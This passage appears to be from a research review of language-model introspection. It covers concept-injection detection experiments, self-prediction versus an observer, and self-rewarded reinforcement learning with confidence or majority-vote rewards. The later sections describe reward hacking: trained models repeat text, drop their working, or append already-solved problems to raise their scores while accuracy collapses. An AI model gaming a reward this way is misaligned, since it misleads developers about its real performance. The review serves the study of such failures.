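Their standard is second-order computation, and they describe what would be better evidence for it. An internal signal that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to several kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it, for instance to express more doubt. The signal should also track the abnormality itself rather than a cue that usually accompanies it, such as the length of the vector.

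Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reject the contrast between anomaly detection and introspection. They argue that detecting a change that arose inside the model counts as introspection by Lindsey's criteria, provided that the report is grounded and internal and doesn't just translate the change into an answer. The disagreement is partly about how much the word "introspection" should require. A developer who wants a warning of collapse can use either kind of detector, as long as collapse triggers it.

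### Noticing without identifying

Models seem to know little about what they have detected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models:

| Model | Highest detection rate in any layer | Highest rate of correct naming in any layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
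| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The rates exclude incoherent replies. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, but they should have resembled the injected concept if the models had partial access to it.

The correct guesses may come from the injection, which keeps pushing the model towards the concept as it writes. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected nearly as many injections, but for injections in the middle and late layers it mentioned the concept much less often. The timing also suggests this, since wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply and correct ones came later, after about 43 words for one of the layers. Qwen seems to detect quickly that something is odd and then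 guess "apple", unless the injection is strong enough to change the guess.

Some of the detections are doubtful too. At many layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed to have received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these false claims, so some real detection remains. But injection clearly made the model more likely to agree with false claims worded like the original question. This effect had barely appeared with simple questions whose answer was obviously "no", like those in Lindsey's control.

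As a warning of collapse, such a report could at best prompt a developer to investigate. Its description of the fault would be of little use and might send the developer looking for the wrong problem.

### A default "no"

Lindsey and colleagues later looked for the mechanism in Gemma-3-27B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model answers "no" by default because of "gate" features in its later layers, which are most active when nothing has been injected. Earlier layers contain hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", each of which becomes more active when an injection pushes the hidden state in a particular direction. Together they inhibit the gates, which lets the model answer "yes". The refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar structure, in which a familiar name suppresses the default apology.

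To test this account, Macar and colleagues returned the gates to their normal activity during injections, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also made the model begin its reply with a claim of detection, to see whether it could still name the concept. Here, returning the gates to normal lowered its success rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming depends much less on the gates. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and naming are largely separate.

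The detector develops after the model has learned to predict text. Gemma's pretrained version reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. Macar and colleagues traced the change in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. After training on example replies, the model still couldn't distinguish injected trials from controls, but it could after *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

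Training can also keep a model from reporting a change it has detected. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that governs refusals, because the model might have learned to deny having thoughts. At a strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In another experiment, they trained a single vector on 400 concepts and added it to the model, which raised detection of 100 other concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald likewise found signs of a "yes" in the middle layers of models that went on to answer "no".

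This partly supports the second position. Training affects the monitor as well as the answers, and a model may deny a change that can still be detected in its hidden states. But training can also create a monitor in a model that had none, and a small correction can make the model report much more.

### Whether and where

Zou and colleagues avoided the problem of a general tendency to say "yes" by asking for a location. Their prompt contained ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one of these positions or at none, and the model had to answer with the label or "none". Only its first output token counted, so it couldn't use its own reply as evidence. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the results were:

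| Model | Correct position, when injected | Correct "none", when not injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

All three models beat the 10% expected from random guessing, so they had information about where the change was. Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance, so size alone wasn't enough for the models to locate a change. The scores are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. False alarms were far more common than in the yes-or-no experiments. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama reported a change in 87% of unaltered prompts.

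Much of the models' ability to report a change and its position depended on two groups of attention heads. A set of 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer helped select the position. Zou and colleagues replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in only 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had their normal outputs, the models reported far fewer changes, even though the router heads still carried information about the position.

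The gate heads also help explain why models miss some concepts. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing a *query* vector **q** with that position's *key* vector **k**. If an injection changes the key by Δ**k** and leaves the query alone, the score changes by

Δ**k** · **q** / √*d*

where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. A large change has no effect on the score if it is at right angles to the query, while a smaller one pointing the same way as the query can have a strong effect. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that the models located well with concepts that they located badly. The main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the well-located concepts, but its projection onto the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times larger. So a model may fail to report a substantial change because its gate heads barely respond to that direction. Whether collapse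 moves hidden states in directions they do respond to is unknown.

### When the change comes from training

An anomaly detector needs a normal state for comparison. Lindsey points out that what counts as normal in a language model depends on the prompt, so the detector can't compare every state with one fixed vector. His experiments gave the model a good deal to compare with, because the weights stayed the same and the injection began only partway through the conversation. In Zou and colleagues' task, the model could compare the altered position with nine unaltered ones.

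Training may leave the model without a fixed reference for detecting changes in its hidden states, because it changes the weights that produce those states and can also change the gates that evaluate them. Suppose each training step moves a hidden state by 0.1 units, the detector's baseline then closes a tenth of the gap between them, and an alarm sounds when the gap reaches 3 units. The gap never exceeds 1 unit, so the state can move 10 units over 100 steps without triggering the alarm. A sudden 10-unit change would trigger it immediately, and a detector with a fixed baseline would catch the gradual change after about 30 steps.

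We don't yet know how far what counts as normal for a language model shifts with its states during training. The injection experiments described here show that some models can detect a sudden disturbance while their weights stay fixed. None of the experiments introduced a change gradually or asked a model whether training had changed it, so they are not evidence about model collapse or about answers that slowly narrow under training. Representational collapse might be even harder to detect, because if a model comes to represent two drugs with the same state, that state could be ordinary for one of them.

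The closest evidence concerns traits that a model acquired in training. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and others (2025), who trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between flats or holidays. How much each feature of the options mattered was set at random and never stated in the training examples. When the model was later asked how heavily it weighed each feature, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind its actual choices, so it could partly describe what it had learned. But a model can describe a present preference without knowing that it is new, and the training may have stored a fact about the preference along with the preference itself.

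A direct test would need two training runs of equal length from the same starting model, one slowly introducing a known fault. Researchers would save versions along the way and ask each whether its processing had changed. If the healthy versions said "yes" as often as the faulty ones, the answers would carry no information about the fault. Researchers could also record the starting model's hidden states on a fixed set of prompts and measure how far each version had moved from them, including versions that reported no change.

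## Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

A developer who has recorded a model's hidden states can measure how they change without asking the model anything. The model's self-report is useful to that developer only if it contains information that would be harder to get from outside. People's reports about themselves often do. A patient knows about her headache before her doctor does, and the doctor may never find out unless she mentions it. But people also learn about themselves from evidence that others could use. A man may realize from his own curt emails that he is in a bad mood, and a colleague who read them could have reached the same conclusion.

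The test for privileged access therefore compares the model with an observer. In *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024), the observer is a second model that can see the first one's inputs and outputs, and both get the same amount of training and computing power. The first model has privileged access if it describes itself more accurately than the observer does. Without the limit on resources, a model could pass by running itself on a question and describing the result, which an observer with a copy of the model could also do.

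Passing the test doesn't show how the model gets its advantage. Singh and colleagues consider privileged access necessary but not sufficient for introspection. Every answer a model gives depends on its hidden states, including answers nobody calls introspective, such as classifying a film review as positive.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own answers. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". They also asked whether the model would give an even number, or choose the option that brings more wealth. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

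The experiment had three steps:

1. Train one model, such as Llama 70B, on 30,000 questions of this kind, using its own behaviour as the correct answers.
2. Train a second model, such as GPT-4o, on the same number and mix of questions about the first model's behaviour.
3. Test both on questions about the first model from six datasets that neither has trained on.

Binder and colleagues ran this in both directions, with these results:

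| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result isn't simply due to one model being the better predictor. A shortage of training examples doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

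They then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this also changed GPT-4o's answers to other questions. The training included no self-prediction tasks. Yet on questions where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their answer internally and then work out the property they were asked about, so that Llama would compute "Fuji" and then "u". This would explain why the predictions changed to match the new behaviour. It would also explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the tone of a film review they would write, since a whole review is too long to simulate before answering.

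The advantage also disappeared on a more practical question, whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make a model change its answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

### Comparison with a near-twin

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) points out that the two models in such a test may just have different tendencies. Suppose Llama tends to continue a list of animals with "lion" and GPT-4o with "tiger". Each would predict itself better than the other does by giving its own most likely continuation, but another model with Llama's tendencies could predict Llama equally well. The observer should therefore be as similar to the model as possible.

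They applied this standard to judgements of grammar by 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random weights they started from. For a pair of sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂, where one is grammatical and the other isn't, a model's internal preference is

log P(*S*₁) − log P(*S*₂)

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer over the other. They then tested how well one model's answers matched its own internal preferences and those of every other model.

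A model's answers matched another model's internal preferences better when the two models were similar. Its answers matched its own preferences slightly less well than this similarity would predict. Even within a single model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, although both the answers and the internal preferences mostly favored the right sentence. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result.

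This weakens the case for introspection, but the questions were about English, not the model. A model can judge a sentence from what it has learned about grammar, without using the probability it would assign to that sentence. The models also had no training in describing themselves, and those in *Looking Inward* predicted themselves poorly before such training. The two results are therefore compatible, but nobody has shown that Llama would predict itself better than a nearly identical model could with the same training.

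Later tests disagree with one another. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. But the other models all came from different families, so similarity could again explain the advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to predict how each would respond to altered prompts, and found that the observer predicted a model's responses as well as the model itself did. These models were much smaller than Llama 70B, and in *Looking Inward* the weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

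The amount of training data may also affect whether a model has an advantage over an observer. Li reports that models have privileged access to some facts about their own computations, especially when there are few examples to learn from. Her explanation is that a model can reuse its existing machinery to describe itself, while an observer has to learn an approximation of that machinery. If so, an observer with enough examples might catch up, at least on some tasks.

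### Labels taken from hidden states

Another approach is to ask a model about a quantity in its own layers. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a model short sentences, such as descriptions of kind or cruel acts, and recorded its hidden states. They chose a direction in those states and labelled each sentence by how far its hidden state lay along that direction. In a new conversation, the model saw a series of sentences with their labels and had to predict the label of the next one.

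Models learned to do this for some directions but not others. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor part of their internal activity, and call this part a "metacognitive space".

Singh and colleagues tested whether the labels can be predicted from the sentences alone. They trained simple classifiers on the vectors that represent the words before any layer has processed them. Given the same number of examples, these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. So the task doesn't require access to the hidden states, though the models may have used it.

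They also shuffled the labels that defined one of the directions, so that it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. This is weaker evidence against introspection, because the shuffled direction might be one that models can't monitor. But the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) notes that performance depends partly on whether a direction has a recognizable meaning, and directions with recognizable meanings have the labels that are easiest to guess from the text.

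A task by Steinmetz Yalon and others (2026) had the same weakness. Models had to report how strongly their stored knowledge competed with a false claim in the prompt, for instance that Rome is the capital of France. Singh and colleagues' classifiers matched or beat the models when given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

### How a question disturbs the state

Developers sometimes ask a model to rate its own state on a numerical scale. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested such ratings on eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. After each reply in a conversation, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, and removed the question before continuing. They compared the ratings with probes trained on hidden states from replies that were, for example, happy or sad. They take no position on whether the models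 experience anything.

The ratings do depend on hidden states. When the researchers pushed a model's hidden states along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. Ratings after a push up and a push down differed by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state.

But the ratings contained little information about the state before the question. Even in the combinations with a clear positive association, the probe's score for the preceding reply explained only 2.0% of the variation in the rating, while the score at the start of the answer to the question explained 13.6%. The question typically moved the score 3.1 standard deviations from where the next message in the real conversation would have put it. An unrelated question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far.

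The ratings weren't specific either. Only 9 of the 32 combinations had a rating that was more strongly associated with the probe for its own state than with any of the other three probes. Larger models did no better on this measure.

The 13.6% figure may be too generous, because the later probe reads the computation that produces the rating and could partly reflect the rating itself. The experiment didn't cover confidence, but if a question about length disturbs the hidden states this much, asking a model how sure it is could disturb the evidence in them too. A developer can avoid the problem by reading a probe before asking the model anything.

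### Preferences that nobody wrote down

A model's report is more trustworthy if it comes from the same source as the behaviour it describes. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for such a source using the method of Plunkett and others. They gave each imaginary character five random weights, for example on the price and noise of a washing machine. They trained a model only on choices made for these characters, then asked it in a separate conversation how it had weighed each attribute.

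A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose well long before it could report its preferences:

| Training checkpoint | Correlation of choices with intended weights | Correlation of reports with actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Between the two checkpoints, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the model can report preferences only if they are stored early enough for its existing language machinery to use them. Results from a 14-billion-parameter model support this idea. That model reported its preferences poorly when training could change all 40 layers, but much better when it could change only the first 10, 15 or 20.

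They then trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, with one faithful and one unfaithful reporter in each pair. For each model, they scored how much every newly trained component contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The similarity between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones. Faithful reporters therefore used more of the same components for both tasks.

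This measure doesn't require anyone to understand the report, but it can't yet certify that an individual model is faithful. The faithful models' scores varied so much that, if they followed a bell curve, about one in six would fall below the unfaithful average. The faithful models were also all built on the later checkpoint and the unfaithful ones on the earlier, so the comparison can't fully separate faithfulness from other effects of longer training.

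The experiment also doesn't demonstrate privileged access. Atkinson and colleagues estimated a model's actual preferences by fitting an ordinary regression to 16 of its choices, then judged its reports against that estimate. An observer with the same choices could run the same regression and match the estimate exactly. The experiment does support grounding, Lindsey's condition that a report depends on the state it describes, but a report can meet that condition and still contain only what an observer could find out.

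### Whose state is it?

One philosophical objection is that a model's judgements about itself rest on information that would fit another system equally well. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, develops this objection from a feature of human introspection. A woman may mistake anxiety for hunger, but she can't feel hungry in the usual way and wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*. On one account, she has this immunity because her feeling of hunger informs her only about herself, so she never has to work out whose hunger it is.

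Zakharova's example of a model without this immunity comes from Comsa and Shanahan (2025), who had a model write a text and then estimate from it whether its temperature setting was high or low. A predictable text suggests a low setting, but the model could judge any other author's text in the same way, so it makes sense to ask whether the setting it has estimated is its own. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared models' judgements of their own temperature with judgements by other models that saw the same prompt and text. According to Singh and colleagues' summary of this work, apparent successes can fail the test for privileged access.

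Zakharova is right about this task, but other self-reports use information that isn't in the text. Even after training on thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o predicted it less accurately than Llama did. Atkinson and colleagues' models reported their preferences without seeing any of their earlier choices, so they had to rely on weights and hidden states that no other system has. A fuel gauge similarly measures the tank it is connected to without needing to identify the car.

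This reply is incomplete, because a model's hidden states may represent someone other than the model. Martorell and Bianchi found that models' ratings of themselves were associated with their ratings of the user almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant". Atkinson and colleagues told their models to imagine being a character, so the reported preferences might be the character's. A monitor could also mistake someone else's state for the model's, for instance by reporting low confidence in the model's answer because the prompt quotes a hesitant witness.

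### Whether the answer is right

When a model uses the same machinery to act and to describe its actions, the overlap helps it report what it does but can prevent it from detecting its mistakes. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is safe for children can correctly predict that it would recommend the drug. A developer could find the error by comparing that prediction with a medical reference, but the model will approve the recommendation if asked to check it, because it will rely on the same false information.

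The same difficulty applies to collapse. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions of its own behaviour partly followed the change. A model whose answers had narrowed might likewise predict the narrower answers correctly, with no sign that its answers had once been more varied.

Self-simulation is also less useful for judging correctness, because a model can compute what it would answer, but whether that answer is true depends on the world. This may be why recent tests have found little evidence that models are especially good at judging their own answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had models from five families predict whether their own and one another's answers were correct. Without extra training, the models were not consistently better at judging their own.

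Agreement between models could hide a real advantage a model has in predicting its own correctness. Suppose two models succeed or fail together on 91% of questions. An observer that knew only when its own answers were right could predict whether the other model was right with 91% accuracy. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) identifies this as a serious confounder in comparisons between probes on a model's own hidden states and probes on another model's. Where a model's own hidden states did give better predictions, they also predicted other models' correctness unusually well, which suggests better representations in general rather than special knowledge of itself.

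In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing questions that only one of two models got right, and found a small advantage for self-knowledge. An advantage this small gives a developer little reason to prefer a model's own assessment to another capable model's.

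## What happens when a model is trained on its own confidence

Some developers train a model on its own confidence, even though that confidence is weak evidence that its answers are right. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates answers, each answer gets a score called a *reward*, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually comes from an outside check, such as an answer key for maths problems. But answer keys are expensive to write, and nobody can write one for an unsolved problem. Computing the reward from the model's own output costs very little.

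There are three main kinds of reward:

- *Self-certainty* measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the answer.
- *Low entropy* rewards the model for concentrating its probability on few tokens.
- *Majority vote* takes several answers to the same question and gives 1 to each attempt that agrees with the most common answer and 0 to the rest.

For an answer of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* possible tokens, let *p*ₜ(*j*) be the probability of token *j* at position *t*. Then

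self-certainty = −(1/*nV*) Σₜ Σⱼ log(*V* · *p*ₜ(*j*))

entropy reward = −(1/*n*) Σₜ *H*(*p*ₜ)

With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a self-certainty of 0, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. The formula weights all tokens equally, so very unlikely tokens have a large effect on the result. If the last three probabilities change to 2.98%, 0.01% and 0.01%, self-certainty rises to 4.10, although the most likely token still has a probability of 97%.

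The correct answer appears nowhere in these formulas. Training on them resembles Roxanne's bootstrapping, except that each reading also adjusts the gauge.

### Early gains

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as its only reward. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes seven answers to each of 128 maths problems.
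2. The training program computes the self-certainty *u* of each answer.
3. It compares each answer with the others to the same problem, using *A* = (*u* − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Because the comparison is relative, the most confident answers count as successes even when all seven are wrong.

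Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition maths problems. They compared Intuitor with the same algorithm using an answer key or a vote among the model's answers:

| Reward | School maths | Competition maths | Writing programs | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
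| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

A model trained with Intuitor nearly matched one trained with the answer key on maths and did better on programming, which wasn't in the training data. After only ten training steps, the Intuitor model scored 81.1% and 61.8% on the two maths tests, slightly above its final scores.

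Part of the improvement came from learning to answer in the expected form. A smaller Qwen model, which had produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat prompts, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on school maths. Training with Intuitor used no correct answers, so the model must already have had most of the arithmetic ability.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated format from correctness in a similar experiment. Over the first 20 steps, the number of right answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288 on a test of about 500 problems. The number of right answers in any format went from 291 to 289, and after 40 steps it had fallen to 235. Models already trained for chat gained little from the method, perhaps because they had less to learn about format.

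The reward signal itself can also improve at first. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty, the signal Intuitor rewards, separated right from wrong answers better after Intuitor training than after training with an answer key.

### How a majority grows

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where majority-vote training leads. They start from a standard objective for reinforcement learning:

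average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ old model)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving them. Suppose the majority answer has a share *p* of the model's probability before the update and *q* after it. Only the majority answer earns a reward, so the average reward is *q*. The cheapest way to reach a given *q* is to scale all responses with the majority answer by one factor and all other responses by another. The objective then becomes

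*q* − β [*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

It is highest where its derivative with respect to *q* is zero:

log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) − log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 1/β

Taking exponentials gives the result:

*q*/(1 − *q*) = e^(1/β) · *p*/(1 − *p*)

The best possible update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, that factor is about 2.72. A share of 60% has odds of 1.5, which become 4.08, or a share of 80%. Repeating the update gives:

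| | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the majority answer | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Chance of a right answer if the majority is right | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Chance of a right answer if the majority is wrong and the rest are right | 40% | 20% | 8% | 3% |

He and colleagues call this *sharpening*. Their theorem states that, with repeated training, the model's probability converges on the answer that had the majority at the start. It makes two assumptions:

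- The most common answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update makes real progress towards the optimum.

The paper's main text states the second assumption only as a requirement that the majority's share keeps rising. That is too weak, because a share could rise forever without passing 70%. The appendix proof requires each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum.

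To check the assumptions, they trained a model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 attempts at every step. The most common answer to each problem never changed. On one problem, its share of the attempts rose from 6.6% to 99.0% in 50 steps. With fewer attempts, the first assumption is less likely to hold. If two answers have true shares of 60% and 40%, a vote among eight attempts will pick the less common one about 17% of the time and tie about 23% of the time.

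The value of β also matters less in practice than the formula implies. Most of the experiments had no penalty for moving, so the optimum would put all the probability on the majority answer at once. The change was gradual because the parameter updates were small.

He et al. only sketch a proof for rewards based on entropy or probability, and they say self-certainty needs a separate analysis. Zhang et al. prove that self-certainty training lowers entropy, but in a simplified model with a separate parameter for each possible output.

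### Rising reward, falling accuracy

For their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 maths problems. They compared rewards based on majority vote with rewards based on an answer key, and tested the model on three maths competitions. At first, the majority vote worked as well as the answer key or better. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the model's accuracy on the competitions and the accuracy of the rewards both fell.

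They then varied four training settings for each of five internal rewards. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse. More attempts per question made the vote more reliable but made training collapse sooner. With 32 attempts it collapsed within 180 steps, while with eight it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

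Their conclusion that every method eventually fails goes slightly beyond their results for self-certainty, which stayed stable in several of the shorter runs but barely improved the model. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for that reward. In its Intuitor run on Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on competition maths fell from 73.43% to zero.

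He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low entropy. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the preference switched, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

This fits the theorem well, but the collapse on large datasets doesn't. If every problem kept its initial majority answer, accuracy would settle at the share of problems where that answer was right, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single attempt and far above zero. Accuracy can also exceed this prediction. In He and colleagues' appendix, a Qwen maths model got 37.3% on 30 competition problems by majority vote among 1,024 attempts. After majority-vote training on the same problems, without their answers, it averaged 48.9% on single attempts.

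In both cases, initial majority answers must have changed. A likely reason is that the model uses the same parameters for all problems, so an update for one problem also alters its answers to others. This can spread useful habits, such as setting out the steps of a calculation, but also habits that make answers agree without making them right.

Lu and colleagues prove that self-certainty training can produce a rise followed by a fall, using a small constructed example. A model gives a low-confidence wrong answer 80% of the time, the right answer 19% of the time, and a high-confidence wrong answer 1% of the time. Compared with the first answer, training multiplies the odds of the right one by a growing factor *f*, and those of the high-confidence wrong one by *f*²:

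| *f* | Low-confidence wrong answer | Right answer | High-confidence wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 9 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 100 | 1% | 16% | 83% |

Someone who stopped at *f* = 9 would conclude that confidence was an excellent reward. The example shows only that such a reversal is possible, but it explains how a reward can help while it is removing the worst answers and do harm once they are gone.

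### Short answers and repeated ones

How a model fails depends on how the reward measures confidence. He et al. found that rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. That probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens. If every token has a probability of 90%, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, so the easiest way for the model to score higher is to leave out its working.

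Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but creates one for repetition. Once a model has repeated a sentence a few times, the next repetition is highly predictable. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average log probability of −0.3, and the model adds 300 repeated tokens at −0.01 each. The average improves to about −0.08, although the added tokens contain nothing new. In the experiments, both rewards that averaged over tokens, one using entropy and the other log probability, led to repetition.

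Training on majority voting or self-certainty failed more gradually, and a model's output can look careful during this kind of failure. Lu and colleagues describe an Intuitor-trained model that was asked to list the divisors of 284. It computed 284/2 = 142, then repeatedly listed and checked the divisors without including 142. Its self-certainty on this problem was 101.60, up from 93.74 earlier in training, when the model was more accurate overall.

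Zhao and colleagues saw a different trick when a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers. After about 100 steps, the model being trained began adding an extra, already solved problem to the end of its answers, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. The trick didn't appear when the scorer changed along with the model, so they concluded that an evolving scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. That conclusion fit their runs, but Lu and colleagues' Intuitor runs also used an evolving scorer, and accuracy still fell to zero. Updating the scorer keeps the model from exploiting one fixed set of weaknesses, but it gives the scorer no information about which answers are right.

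### Which signals reveal the collapse

A developer without an answer key would need to notice the collapse from something else. The experiments suggest several candidates, but most of them also change when training goes well:

| Signal | When training fails | When training works |
|---|---|---|
| The rewarded confidence or agreement | Rises | Rises |
| Entropy | Usually falls | Usually falls |
| Answer length | Shrinks or grows, depending on the reward | Can also shrink or grow |
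| Repetition | Often grows | Can shrink |
| Accuracy against an answer key | Falls | Rises |

Falling entropy is a poor warning of collapse because training with a correct answer key lowers entropy too. He et al. found that it fell faster with majority voting, but a developer would need a comparable healthy run to judge whether the drop was too fast. In their comparison of models, those with higher initial entropy collapsed sooner, so low entropy at the start isn't a bad sign either.

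Answer length is a useful sign of collapse mainly when it changes abruptly. In some of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the collapse came with a sudden drop in answer length and extremely large gradients. A developer can see both without labels, but by then the training has already failed. Length also changed in successful runs. Intuitor made the smallest Qwen model's answers shorter, because they contained less nonsense, and the larger model's answers longer, because that model wrote out more of its reasoning.

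Repetition is easier to interpret, since nobody wants a model to keep repeating itself. But it misses other failures, and the early signs may be small. In Lu and colleagues' Intuitor run, the most frequent word in an answer made up 9.07% of its words on average at the best stage of training and 11.53% at the end. Zhang and colleagues counted words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a new step in reasoning. Their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's answers fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 training steps. It was already falling while accuracy improved, so a developer couldn't tell from the count alone when to stop training.

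Lu and colleagues also tested whether filtering out suspicious answers during training would prevent the decline. They set thresholds for self-certainty, entropy and the variation of self-certainty within an answer, based on the values at which accuracy had begun to fall in a preliminary run. Intuitor's final accuracy was 62.7% without a filter, 64.3% with the self-certainty filter, 65.6% with the variation filter and 61.4% with the entropy filter. Two of the filters helped a little, but choosing the thresholds required labelled answers.

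The *Model Collapse Step*, a measure proposed by He and colleagues, is the training step at which *reward accuracy* falls below 1%. Models that last longer under majority-vote training also tend to gain more from training with an answer key, so a short training run that continues until collapse can help a developer choose between models. Across seven models, the measure closely matched the gains from full training and required 5.6 times fewer tokens.

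The measure needs labels by the paper's own definition, although the paper describes it as needing none. Reward accuracy is the share of attempts for which the majority vote gives the same reward as an answer key would, so computing it requires the key. The method saves computing time, but the developer still has to supply the answers.

Narrowing also makes the training signal less accurate. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and all are wrong. If three give the same wrong answer, they earn a reward they shouldn't, while the other five correctly earn nothing. Reward accuracy is 5/8. After sharpening, all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, so all eight are rewarded and reward accuracy falls to zero. The model was no better at the problem before sharpening, but its mistakes varied more, so fewer of them were rewarded.

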